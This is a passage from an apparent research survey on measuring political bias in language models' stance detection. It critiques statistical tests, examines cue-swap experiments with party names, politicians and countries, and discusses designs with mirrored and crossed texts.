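The two sides also cover different topics. "Against atheism" counts as right-leaning, but the list of left-leaning stances has no "for atheism", so any difficulty with tweets about atheism lowers the right-leaning score alone. Climate change has the opposite problem, because very few of the SemEval tweets about it are "against". Adding "for atheism" to the left would even out the topics, but it would leave the larger problem in place, since those tweets would be "for" as well. (Elsewhere the paper does call belief in atheism left-leaning, but its example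 is a prayer that begins "Papa God".)

The Elections tweets are better in this respect because each side is "for" one candidate and "against" the other, so a model that overuses "against" gains something on both sides. The effect cancels completely only if both sides have the same mix of "for" and "against", which a fully crossed design ensures.

### What the t-tests measure

Ng and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the gaps between right-leaning and left-leaning scores average zero. The statistic is the mean gap divided by its standard error:

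t = mean gap / (standard deviation of the gaps / √n)

Each model has twelve gaps, one for each pairing of three datasets with four prompts. For Llama 2 13B, the paper reports a mean gap of −1.1 points (slightly better performance on the left) and a t-value of +4.87. These two numbers are inconsistent because their signs differ. Even ignoring the sign, a t-value that large would require the twelve gaps to have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, but the four printed gaps for this model on the Elections tweets alone range from 6 to 44 points.

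The numbers do fit if the test used absolute gaps, which count a 20-point gap as 20 whether it favours the left or the right. Recalculating the statistic from the printed scores gives about 4.7 with absolute gaps and about −0.1 with signed ones.

A test on absolute gaps can't show a political lean, because absolute values are never negative and their mean is above zero whenever the gaps vary at all. Suppose the true gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so that there is no lean in either direction. The absolute gaps then have a mean of 0.80 standard deviations and a spread of 0.60, which gives

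t ≈ (0.80 / 0.60) × √n ≈ 1.32 × √n

That is about 4.6 for the twelve gaps of one model and about 6.5 for the 24 gaps of one prompt (eight models on three datasets). The reported values are 4.4 to 6.5 for the models and 6.1 to 7.3 for the prompts. These are roughly the values the tests would produce if the models leaned left as often and as far as they leaned right.

Sampling error can't explain most of the individual gaps. With so many tweets on each side, it is at most about 2.4 points on a single gap, and 20 of the 32 gaps printed for the Elections tweets are larger than 20 points. The models labelled the two sides' tweets very differently, but the side they favoured varied by model and prompt. With the prompt that omits the target, Falcon 40B scored 74 points higher on the right-leaning tweets and Llama 2 7B scored 43 points higher on the left-leaning ones. GPT-3.5 scored 18 points higher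 on the left-leaning tweets when it reasoned step by step, and 38 points higher on the right-leaning ones when it also had to consider political bias.

It is also unclear which side the models handled better in each dataset. According to the text, they did better on the left for the Elections tweets, but in the printed scores the right-leaning figure is higher in 24 of 32 comparisons, and by an average of 20 points over all 32. The SemEval scores contradict the text in the opposite direction. The text describes better performance on the right, but Mistral, for example, scores 0.72 on the left and 0.42 on the right with the simplest prompt. Swapped headings in the table would explain both contradictions, but the text could equally be wrong. GPT-3.5 also has the same four overall scores on SemEval and Elections 2016, to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

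The conclusion that all the models share roughly the same bias doesn't follow either. Their average gaps range from 6.7 points favouring the left (UL2) to 8.9 points favouring the right (GPT-3.5). With only twelve widely scattered gaps per model, a statistical test would detect only very large differences between models. The study's most useful finding is how unstable the gaps are. Testing one of these models with one prompt on one dataset could have shown a large bias in either direction.

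### Dialect and text complexity

A model may recognise one side less well because of how that side's supporters write. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* provides some evidence on this by comparing dialects and levels of complexity. The study labelled existing datasets for both attributes automatically. It used a language model trained on tweets to estimate whether each tweet about Trump, Joe Biden or Bernie Sanders was in African American or Standard American English. It used the Flesch readability formula, which is based on sentence and word length, to sort debate posts and a second set of tweets into four levels of complexity.

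The groups were very uneven in size, with 339 tweets in African American English and 20,575 in Standard American English, so the researchers drew 1,000 random samples with equal group sizes and the same balance of stances in each group, and averaged the results. Each sample had 262 debate posts or 160 tweets per complexity level.

The absolute difference in recall between complexity groups, averaged over targets and stances, was 7 points for Llama 3 8B, 8 for GPT-3.5, 12 for Mistral and Flan-T5, and 20 for Falcon. The gaps between dialects ranged from 4 to 9 points, and GPT-3.5 had the smallest. The abstract presents an association between African American English and opposition to Trump as a main finding, but the results section describes very little dialect bias, with only weak effects in Flan-T5.

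The section is closer to the data. These averages also ignore the direction of each gap, so chance alone makes them positive. The 339 tweets divide into about 57 for each combination of politician and stance. With so few tweets, a model that treated both dialects identically would still show an average absolute gap of about 4 or 5 points, and GPT-3.5's gap is no larger. Drawing 1,000 samples doesn't solve the problem, because each sample contains the same 339 tweets in African American English.

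The 40-point gap for Mistral on posts opposing marijuana is too large to dismiss in this way, but it also rests on few texts. If simple posts are spread evenly across topics and stances, only about 19 oppose marijuana. Mistral also tended to label complex posts as opposing marijuana. Other associations varied by model. Mistral, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 tended to label complex posts as supporting Barack Obama, while Falcon tended to label them as opposing him.

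The models were told to answer only FAVOR or AGAINST, but Llama gave neither answer for 61% of the tweets in the dialect test, and Mistral gave neither for 22%. Part of the apparent difference in recognising stances could therefore be a difference in how often a model follows the instructions.

If opponents of a policy write more simply than its supporters, associations like Mistral's would produce a gap between the sides even if the model had no preference about the policy. The study doesn't measure how often that happens, because it balances complexity and stance before comparing the groups.

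### Reddit comments on the Israel–Gaza war

Oded (2026) is a newer study of Reddit comments. It shares its main title, *Whose Side Are You On?*, with the study of politicians' posts by Osman and colleagues, but the two are unrelated. Of 1,057 comments, one annotator labelled 309 as pro-Israel, 462 as pro-Palestinian and 286 as undefined. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then labelled the same comments with several prompts. Its labels matched the annotator's on 86.96% of comments with a carefully developed prompt and 83.55% with a plain zero-shot prompt, a difference that was just significant at the 5% level on McNemar's test.

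Those two percentages compare prompts, with both sides pooled. The study's per-side figures are for a cheaper classifier. Oded trained it on about 42,000 comments, most of them labelled by GPT-4o mini, and used it to label 2.7 million. The classifier labelled 40 of the 309 pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian (12.9%) and 30 of the 462 pro-Palestinian comments as pro-Israel (6.5%). The difference is 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 11 if the comments are treated as independent.

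In the test set, the errors nearly cancel because there were more pro-Palestinian comments, so the pro-Israel side had a net loss of only ten comments. With 1,000 comments from each side, its net loss would be about 65. Such errors also distort comparisons of how the two camps behave, since some of each camp's comments are counted in the other's average. Reddit users scored pro-Israel comments 5.3 points higher on average, and the estimated difference rose to 6.8 when Oded corrected for these errors.

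The imbalance may have come from GPT-4o mini's labelling of the training data or from the smaller classifier. It may also reflect the annotator's judgement, because every error rate here measures disagreement with one person. The fine-tuned model in the Telegram study also misassigned pro-Israel texts more often, but that study relied on a single annotator too.

### Left, right and centre in news articles

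Other researchers have asked models, including newer ones, to judge the political leaning of news articles. This task differs from recognising a stance towards a target, but it has the same problem of uneven errors.

In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 1,022 sets of three articles to GPT-3.5. The articles in each set covered the same event, and human labels placed one on the left, one in the centre and one on the right. GPT-3.5 recognised the right-leaning articles considerably better than the left-leaning ones. It labelled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles as centre, about 6 percentage points more than for the right-leaning articles.

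Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-3.5 leans left. They reason that a left-leaning reader would find left-leaning articles normal and notice the slant in right-leaning ones. One could argue just as plausibly that a model best recognises the side whose language it has learned best, which would make the same gap evidence of a lean to the right. Inferring a model's politics from a gap in recognition therefore requires an independent reason to prefer one of these theories.

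Another possible explanation, which involves no politics, is that a slant is harder to notice when it appears late in a long article. The left-leaning articles were longer, averaging 1,111 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 794 for the right-leaning ones, and Lin and colleagues found that the slanted sentences in the left-leaning articles usually came late. If GPT-3.5's idea of the centre were shifted to the left, it should also have labelled centrist articles as right-leaning more often than left-leaning. It did, but only by about one percentage point.

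The gap varied by topic. It was largest for articles about media coverage of the Trump administration, where GPT-3.5 labelled right-leaning articles as centre more often than left-leaning ones, by 58 points. The largest gap in the other direction was 44 points, for articles about quotation and citation in journalism. There were dozens of topics, with about 80 articles each. If a topic's articles split evenly between left, centre and right, the standard error of its gap is around 14 points, so chance would produce gaps of more than 30 points in a few topics. The Trump gap is larger than chance would be likely to produce, but most of the others are not.

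Lin and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap. Instructing GPT-3.5 to avoid bias and stereotypes cut it from 6 points to 1, but mainly because the model detected less slant on either side. The share of slanted articles it detected fell from 15.4% to 6.7%. A version that they fine-tuned only on left-leaning articles had a gap of exactly zero, even though it labelled every centrist article as left-leaning and almost certainly did the same to the right-leaning ones. The gap was zero because the measure counts only articles that the model wrongly labels as centre, and this version never used that label.

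Newer models still do poorly on this task. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 12,000 articles divided equally between the three labels, so guessing would score 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.0%, GPT-5 47.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 37.3%. The commercial models overused the centre label, as GPT-3.5 had. Llama 3.1 8B instead rated articles further to the right than their reference labels. Kennedy and colleagues call this a left-wing bias, an interpretation that relies on the same theory Lin and colleagues use.

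Kennedy and colleagues also had the models write summaries with a deliberate slant and asked Gemini 3 Pro to label them. Gemini gave the intended label to 84.5% of Claude's left-leaning summaries and 61.3% of its right-leaning ones, and most of the other models showed a gap in the same direction. Either Claude wrote less convincingly for the right or Gemini recognised right-leaning text less well, and the results of this experiment don't show which.

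A classifier can favour the left even when its training data are balanced. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to sort news articles into left and right, which correctly identifies 77% of left articles and 70% of right articles. The model has no neutral label, so it assigns every article it misses to the opposing side. On a balanced test set, it labels 53.4% of articles left and 46.6% right. The paper calls the model's performance on the two classes comparable, which is reasonable for measuring much larger skews, but a 7-point gap would matter in a close comparison.

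### Changing a model's politics

None of these comparisons shows whether a model's politics cause its uneven errors. Testing that requires changing the politics while keeping the model and the task the same.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued training RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, then trained each version to detect hate speech and misinformation. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.8 for the version trained on right-leaning news. On hate speech against Christians, the right-leaning version scored higher, at 89.6 compared with 87.8. When detecting misinformation, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*,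 while right-leaning versions did the reverse.

So political training data can shift errors from one group to another. But the hate-speech effects were small, one or two points for most groups, and the tasks did not test stance recognition. Modern models also go through much more training after they first learn from text, so we can't infer much about them from the size of the effect in RoBERTa.

Changing a model's politics through the prompt has a limited effect as well. In role-play experiments by Debevc and colleagues, the group a post attacked affected hate-speech detection more than the assigned role did. When the models classified sentiment towards topics, agreement was highest with no role or a centrist one, so strong political roles seem to have interfered with the task. Debevc and colleagues present these experiments as a test of sensitivity to political roles, which is narrower than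 a full audit of fairness. A role can change the tone of a model's answers without changing the associations the model learned in training, so a small effect from role prompts doesn't show that those associations are harmless.

### Size, direction and stability

Where researchers trained a classifier and counted errors on each side, the gaps are usually moderate. The Reddit classifier's cross-side errors differ by 6.5 points and the news classifier's recall by 7. Even scores that look almost identical can be consistent with a gap of this size. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.856 on documents that support a claim and 0.848 on documents that oppose it, for a fine-tuned model tested on topics it had not seen in training. If the two kinds of document were equally common and the model confused them only with each other, that difference of 0.8 points in F1 would correspond to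 about 5 points in recall. (These are also answer words, not political sides.)

Gaps above 20 points come mainly from prompted models of 2023 that performed poorly overall, and they change direction so easily that they are weak evidence of the models' politics. But they show that a bad prompt can cause large errors. A researcher who used one of those models to estimate public opinion could have concluded that the wrong side had more support.

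Comparisons have not found that language models consistently recognise one side better. GPT-3.5 recognised right-leaning news articles better than left-leaning ones, while the classifier in *Directional Hallucinations* did better on the left. Pro-Israel texts had more cross-side errors than those from the other side in the Reddit study and with two of the three Telegram methods, but fewer with the third.

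There is even less evidence about the models people use now. The newest models in these left–right comparisons, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and they judged the slant of whole articles. GPT-5.6 made few cross-side errors in the Chinese conversations that Li and colleagues tested. The very large gaps of 2023 are therefore unlikely to recur in that form, but GPT-5.6 could easily still apply the neutral label to one side more than the other.

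## Does a model's answer change when only a name or source changes?

Texts from opposing sides differ in topic, length, tone and much else, so a recall gap doesn't show that a model is reacting to the side itself. The two texts in a cue-swap pair differ only in a name, party or source and have the same correct answer. If the model's answer changes more between the two texts than between repeated runs on the same text, the swapped detail must be the cause.

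### Building and scoring a cue-swap pair

The auditor starts with a text whose stance is clear regardless of who wrote it. For example, one Austrian election manifesto proposes incentives for people with a migration background to train as teachers, which is favourable to immigrants. The auditor then inserts each party's name in turn ("We Greens want...", "We Social Democrats want...") and keeps everything else fixed, including the question and the permitted answers. The model labels each version in a separate conversation, so it can't compare them. A version that names no party serves as a control.

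The last step is to count the changed answers by direction. Suppose a model labels 200 such statements, first as the Greens' and then as those of the far-right Freedom Party, and its answer changes on 50 of them. In 44 cases the answer moves towards "against immigration" and in 6 it moves towards "for". The swap changes 25% of the answers, and the net shift is 38 statements, or 19 points. McNemar's formula works here too, with the two directions as b and c:

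χ² = (|44 − 6| − 1)² / 50 = 27.4

That is far above the threshold of 3.84. If the 50 changes had split evenly, the model would be just as unstable but would not lean either way. Labelling the same version twice shows how many answers change without any swap. The control shows whether the shift comes from the Greens' name, the Freedom Party's or both.

### Party names on Austrian immigration statements

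Political scientists ran this experiment on people first. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. They removed the original party labels, then randomly assigned each statement to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party, the Freedom Party or no party. The coders decided whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear.

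The coders labelled statements more positively when they carried the Greens' name and more negatively when they carried the Freedom Party's. The two mainstream parties had no detectable effect. (The abstract has the coders choosing the anti-immigration label less often for the radical right, but the regression results point the other way, so this is probably a slip.)

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models. Each model labelled all five versions of the 200 statements ten times, and the most frequent label was used. The table compares each party with the no-party control. A positive coefficient means more favourable labels. For example, a coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of a more favourable label by about 2.9. The percentage-point changes for the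 People's Party are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Party named | Coefficient, people | Coefficient, models | Models: change in "positive" | Models: change in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 1.03 | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 | −2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

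Unlike the people, the models also reacted to the mainstream parties, although the effect of the People's Party was small. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. With that instruction, the names of the two left-leaning parties pushed labels slightly further towards "positive".

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect models more than people. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), they estimate that naming the Greens in a statement near the middle of the scale raises the probability of a "positive" label by about 46 points for models and 22 for people. The 13.9 points in the table are an average over all statements, including many too clear for a party name to make a difference, so that figure is not comparable with the 22-point estimate for people.

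The comparison with people is also imprecise, because each coder saw a statement only once, with one party or none. When the party changes in the human data, the coder usually changes too. With the Social Democrats' name added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while people's labels moved in both directions about equally often. Some of the movement in people's labels is disagreement between coders. The models do seem to apply party reputations more rigidly than people do, but this design can't show exactly how much more.

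The effect also depends on the topic. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues, and found no systematic difference between the parties. But adding any party's name to a statement made GPT-3.5's answers more negative and GPT-4o's less negative. A difference from the no-party control can therefore reflect a reaction to party politics in general, so an auditor should also compare the parties with one another.

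A model can show a large cue-swap effect without a large recall gap. If most of the Greens' real statements favour immigration and most of the Freedom Party's oppose it, the party names make the model more likely to answer correctly for both, by similar amounts. The names can mislead it on texts that depart from the party line, such as a Freedom Party proposal that welcomes skilled migrants.

### Politicians' names in news sentences

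*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) changes the name of the person the text is about, whereas the Austrian experiments change the name of the speaker. It inserts the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, equally split between positive, neutral and negative sentiment towards the person. Seven models classified that sentiment in six languages, producing nearly 25 million answers. The task is sentiment classification, but it is closer to stance recognition than a judgement of overall tone is, because the sentiment is tied to a target.

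Their inconsistency measure is based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of answers is. For sentence i, let pₖ be the share of names for which the model gives label k. Then

Hᵢ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Inconsistency = (H₁ + H₂ + ... + Hₘ) / m

where m is the number of sentences. If the model gives the same label for every name, the entropy is 0. If it answers "neutral" for 90% of names and "negative" for 10%, the entropy is 0.47 with logarithms to base 2. An even split between the three labels gives the maximum, 1.58.

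Inconsistency was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language. That alone doesn't show a political lean, because entropy measures only how much the answers vary across names. The score would be the same whether the 10% of names that received "negative" all belonged to far-right politicians or were a random mixture.

Elbouanani and colleagues averaged the sentiment labels by political alignment. The models labelled politicians of the left, centre-left and centre more positively than average, and those of the right and far right more negatively. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was more biased.

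This kind of bias could produce a recall gap between left and right, even in a crossed design where the right is "for Trump" and "against Clinton" and the left is the reverse. A model that rates texts about Trump too negatively and texts about Clinton too positively would have lower recall on both of the right's stances and higher recall on both of the left's. The design shouldn't cancel this bias, because the test is meant to detect it. No one has tested whether the sentiment results carry over to stance recognition, or how large the gap would be.

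### Country labels and nationalities

Experiments with countries have found larger changes, but they measure which side a model judges to be right. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 historical events involving the US, the UK, China and the Soviet Union, each with a neutral description and two opposing national viewpoints. They asked four models which viewpoint was correct, with "both incorrect or misleading" and "both equally correct" as further options. The viewpoints had no country labels in one condition, correct labels in another and swapped labels in a third.

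The table shows how often the models answered "both incorrect" for the US and China.

| Model | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 7.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.8% | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| GigaChat-Max | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

For Llama 4 Maverick, adding the correct labels raised the rate by about 21 points, from 4.8% to 26.2%, and swapping them raised it another 50 points, to 76.2%. The comparison used only 14 events, with three runs of each, so these percentages represent 2, 11 and 32 answers out of 42.

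A model that rejects both viewpoints after the swap could be right. In an example about the Greek Civil War, the American viewpoint describes US support for the Greek government as a defence of democracy, and the Soviet one condemns outside interference. With the labels swapped, the Soviet Union appears to be praising the Truman Doctrine. "Misleading" is then a reasonable answer, so the two versions have different correct answers and aren't a true cue-swap pair. After the swap, Llama answered "both incorrect" more than 70% of the time for all six pairs of countries, including the US and the UK. This uniform pattern suggests that Llama was reacting to mislabelled text rather than favouring one geopolitical camp.

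In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models, including DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 2, rate their agreement with 4,800 AI-written statements on 24 topics. Each statement appeared with no source and with nine attributions, including "a person" and a person from China, the US or France.

Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered all four models' agreement with it. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points across all topics. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's fall of 4.5 was not significant. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person"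 and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias but don't attribute it to hostility. They suggest that the models treat people as sharing their government's position and mark a statement down when it doesn't fit. In the Taiwan case, DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement favouring universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the source was American. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) also interprets these cases as sensitivity to whether a position fits its source, but cautions that a model's written reasoning doesn't prove how it reached its rating.

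A crossed design could separate the two explanations. If the model attributes less credibility to Chinese people in general, a Chinese source should lower its agreement with statements both for and against Taiwan's independence. If the model instead responds to how well the statement fits its source, a Chinese source should lower agreement only with statements for independence. To test stance recognition, an experimenter would ask the model which side each statement takes, and the model could label all of them correctly even if its agreement fell to zero.

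Politicians' names can also change a model's support for a message. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) put the names of three Spanish party leaders on identical posts and had models judge the posts while playing different voters. A rival's name usually reduced support, while the name of the leader closest to the voter made little difference. The name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the right-wing party Vox, reduced support the most overall. This study, too, measured approval, so its results would matter for a stance recogniser only if a model's approval of a message affected its judgement of what the message supports.

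### Can a speaker's identity be legitimate evidence?

The main objection to cue-swap tests is that a good reader should sometimes change their answer when the speaker changes. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants," which could be a promise of help or a threat until the reader knows the speaker's party.

Bayes' rule shows how much the name should matter. If nine in ten of a party's statements on immigration oppose it, the odds that a statement from that party is against immigration are 9 to 1 before anyone reads it. If the text is ambiguous, and equally likely to come from a supporter or an opponent, the odds stay at 9 to 1 and "against" is the sensible label. But if the text is fifty times as likely to come from a supporter, the odds become 9 to 50. The chance that the speaker is against immigration is then about 15%, so the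 label should be "for". A rational reader therefore relies on the name when the text is ambiguous but rarely changes the label because of it when the text is clear, so the auditor should choose clear texts.

The Austrian results partly fit this pattern. The models' labels were most likely to change for statements they had labelled neutral when no party was named. But the OpenAI models were also more likely than people to change "positive" to "neutral" when they saw the Freedom Party's name. That is harder to justify, because the text had been clear enough to label without the name.

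Much of the disagreement is about what the gold label represents. The author's party is relevant evidence if the label records the author's real position, but it matters much less if the label records the position that the text conveys, which is what the Austrian coders had to judge. The models' reaction to a party's name is most clearly an error when the instructions rule out using the party as evidence and the name still changes the answer.

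Relying on names can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it mislabel more statements from speakers who depart from their party's line. Suppose a party makes 100 statements about immigration, 80 against it and 20 for it, and a model that ignores the party's name labels 80% of each kind correctly. If using the name raises this to 95% for the statements against immigration and lowers it to 50% for those in favour, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, but half of the statements in favour now get the wrong label. A researcher who used these labels to find out whether the party had softened its position would be partly assuming that it hadn't. For that purpose, it would be better to hide the name, even if this lowered overall accuracy.

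### Plausibility checks, fictional names and controls

Swapping names can also make a sentence implausible. If a text says that "US President Donald Trump" did something, replacing him with a Spanish opposition leader makes the sentence false, and the model may react to the falsehood. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore excluded sentences that identified the original person through a specific event or office, such as one about Angela Merkel negotiating a grand coalition. Their rules still accept a sentence in which someone recommends that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties, on the grounds that another name could replace Mussolini's. With Jacinda Ardern's name, the sentence would be historically impossible, and a change in the label would be weak evidence that the model was reacting to her politics. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* suggests having a model check whether each attribution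 is plausible, although that model might find moderate statements implausible more often for one party than for another. People could check a sample of its judgments for this bias.

To keep the politicians' reputations from affecting the results, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician that matched their gender, birth year and country. With these names, most of the political differences disappeared and inconsistency fell, which is good evidence that political associations had caused most of the bias. Some differences remained because the models rated women's names more positively and Russian and other non-Western names more negatively. Invented names can also introduce bias, so an auditor needs several for each side.

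Accuracy also rose slightly with fictional names. The experiment paired every politician with every sentence, so a name carried no information about the correct label, and the rise doesn't show that real names are useless as evidence. *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (Maab, Hassan and Haider, 2026) ran a more relevant test, taking news sentences about their original subjects and replacing the names with pronouns or vague descriptions. When a pronoun replaced the main name, Llama-8B's accuracy at labelling the sentences left, centre or right fell from 54.0% to 48.9%, and Qwen-14B's fell from 47.9% to 44.7%, so the names seem to have carried some useful information. Qwen-7B, which did no better than guessing with the original names, improved slightly.

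When a pronoun or a vague description replaced a name, Qwen-14B changed its left–centre–right label on 24.7% of sentences but its judgement of whether a sentence was biased on only 4.4%. Maab and colleagues take this as a sign that judgements of bias are more stable. But Qwen-14B called nearly every sentence biased, including most of the unbiased ones, and a model that always gives the same answer will pass any cue-swap test. Auditors therefore need to report accuracy as well as how many answers changed. The study also swapped some names for those of opposing groups, but such a swap can reverse a sentence's stance, so those versions need new gold labels.

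A no-cue control helps to show which name changes the answer, but removing the name doesn't always hide the speaker. In the Spanish experiment, Abascal's own posts received the least support even without his name. The models may have been responding to what the posts argued, or they may have recognised the author from the wording. In a stance test, an auditor could ask the model to guess the speaker of each unnamed text and analyse the correctly guessed texts separately. Adding the true name to those texts gives the model little new information, so a small change in its answers would not show that the speaker's identity has no effect on them.

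## How can texts from opposing sides be made equally hard?

Both copies in a cue-swap pair make the same argument, so the pair can show that a name changes a model's answer, but not whether the model understands one side's arguments better than the other's. Testing for that difference requires texts that take opposite sides, which may not be equally hard. One side may use more sarcasm, quote its opponents more often or rely on coded phrases that outsiders miss.

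Suppose a model recognises 90% of direct posts and 50% of sarcastic ones, whichever side they come from. If 10% of side A's posts and 40% of side B's are sarcastic, recall is 86% on A and 74% on B. This 12-point gap would distort an estimate of public opinion, but it arises entirely because side B's posts are sarcastic more often. To separate differences in the texts from bias in the model, an auditor can either write equally hard texts for both sides or measure how hard real texts are and adjust for it.

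### Writing mirrored pairs

One way to make a mirrored pair is to edit a text as little as possible while reversing its stance. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) does this in ProbVAA, a dataset built from 239 policy statements in voting-advice applications from seven European countries. Native speakers wrote two reversed versions of each statement, a negated one that added "not" and an inverted one that changed the main verb, or an adjective if that didn't work. For example, "The state should raise fuel tax" would become "The state should not raise fuel tax" and "The state should lower fuel tax". ChatGPT also wrote three paraphrases of each statement, which serve as a control because the meaning stays the same.

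ProbVAA tests a model's own opinions. A model that agrees with a statement should agree with its paraphrases and disagree with its reversals. Six students took the same test on a sample of 50 statements. The table uses Cohen's κ to show how well the answers to each version matched the answers to the original, from 1 (perfect agreement) to −1 (perfect reversal). The largest model tested, Llama 2 70B, is now old.

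| | Paraphrased | Negated | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |

Even the students didn't fully reverse their answers. That can be reasonable for inverted statements, since someone who likes the current fuel tax will reject both raising and lowering it. People have less reason to reject both a statement and its negation, so the students probably misread some of the negated statements. A reversed text can therefore be harder than the original, even when the two differ by one word.

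ProbVAA's original statements are politically uneven. Left-leaning and centrist parties tended to agree with them, and right-leaning parties tended to disagree. If an auditor used the originals as the left's texts and the negated versions as the right's, the right's texts would contain more negation, and a model that handles negation badly would seem to have trouble with conservative views. The auditor could fix this by starting half of the pairs from statements that the right supports. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) extends ProbVAA with small rewrites. Some reverse the meaning, while others only move the emphasis ("It is fuel tax that the state should raise"), which helps to show how much of a change in the answers is due to grammar alone.

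Another way is to write the two opposing statements separately. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo generate 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. They used this dataset, TwinViews-13k, to check whether reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, give one side higher scores. Some pairs match closely. On family leave, the left-leaning statement is that the law should mandate it, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide. Other pairs aren't about quite the same thing. On clean energy, the left-leaning statement is that it will bring jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one is against subsidies.

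According to the paper, GPT-3.5 was told to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the printed prompt is only a request for left-leaning and right-leaning statements with a topic. An auditor who uses these pairs should therefore check that their style and length match.

| Method | What stays the same | What varies besides stance |
|---|---|---|
| Negation (ProbVAA) | Topic and nearly all the words | The word "not" |
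| Inversion (ProbVAA) | Topic and most of the words | A verb or adjective, and sometimes the strength of the claim |
| Separate statements (TwinViews-13k) | Topic | Argument, vocabulary, tone and length |

Matching the texts more closely makes the test narrower. ProbVAA's pairs can't show whether a model understands the arguments that each side typically makes, because both versions use the same argument. TwinViews-13k includes some of those arguments, but a gap between the sides on its pairs is harder to interpret.

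### Separating the side from the answer word

Matching the texts doesn't remove the problem in the SemEval comparison, where one side was almost always "for" and the other "against". A crossed design does. For example, an auditor could show a model texts by supporters and opponents of legal abortion and ask about each text twice, once with the legalisation of abortion as the target and once with the pro-life movement. Changing the target reverses the correct answer and leaves the text untouched. Suppose recall comes out as follows:

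| | Correct answer "for" | Correct answer "against" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of legal abortion | 70% (target: legalisation) | 90% (target: pro-life movement) | 80% |
| Opponents of legal abortion | 60% (target: pro-life movement) | 80% (target: legalisation) | 70% |
| Average | 65% | 85% | 75% |

The model recognises supporters 10 points better than opponents, but it also scores 20 points higher when the correct answer is "against". If the auditor had asked only about legalisation, the model would have scored 70% for supporters and 80% for opponents. It would have seemed to recognise opponents better, but only because it tends to answer "against".

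The averages must give each cell equal weight. If one target is harder than the other, that lowers one cell in each row, so the effect cancels out when the sides are compared. If the auditor instead used separate texts for each cell, with 300 "for" and 100 "against" texts from supporters and the reverse from opponents, pooled recall would be 75% on both sides and the 10-point gap would disappear.

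An auditor can't replace this design with a standard correction for "against", because models differ in which answer they favour. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection*, show that for the feminist movement, BERT's answers tended towards "against" and GPT-2's towards "for". (Both are small models from before 2020.)

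Another option is to avoid the two answer words altogether. Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, converted seven datasets into pairs of texts and trained models to classify whether both texts in a pair take the same side. This improved performance on some datasets but not others. An audit could usefully compare a model's accuracy on pairs of two A texts with its accuracy on pairs of two B texts, because when a model wrongly puts an A text and a B text on the same side, the error doesn't show which one it misread.

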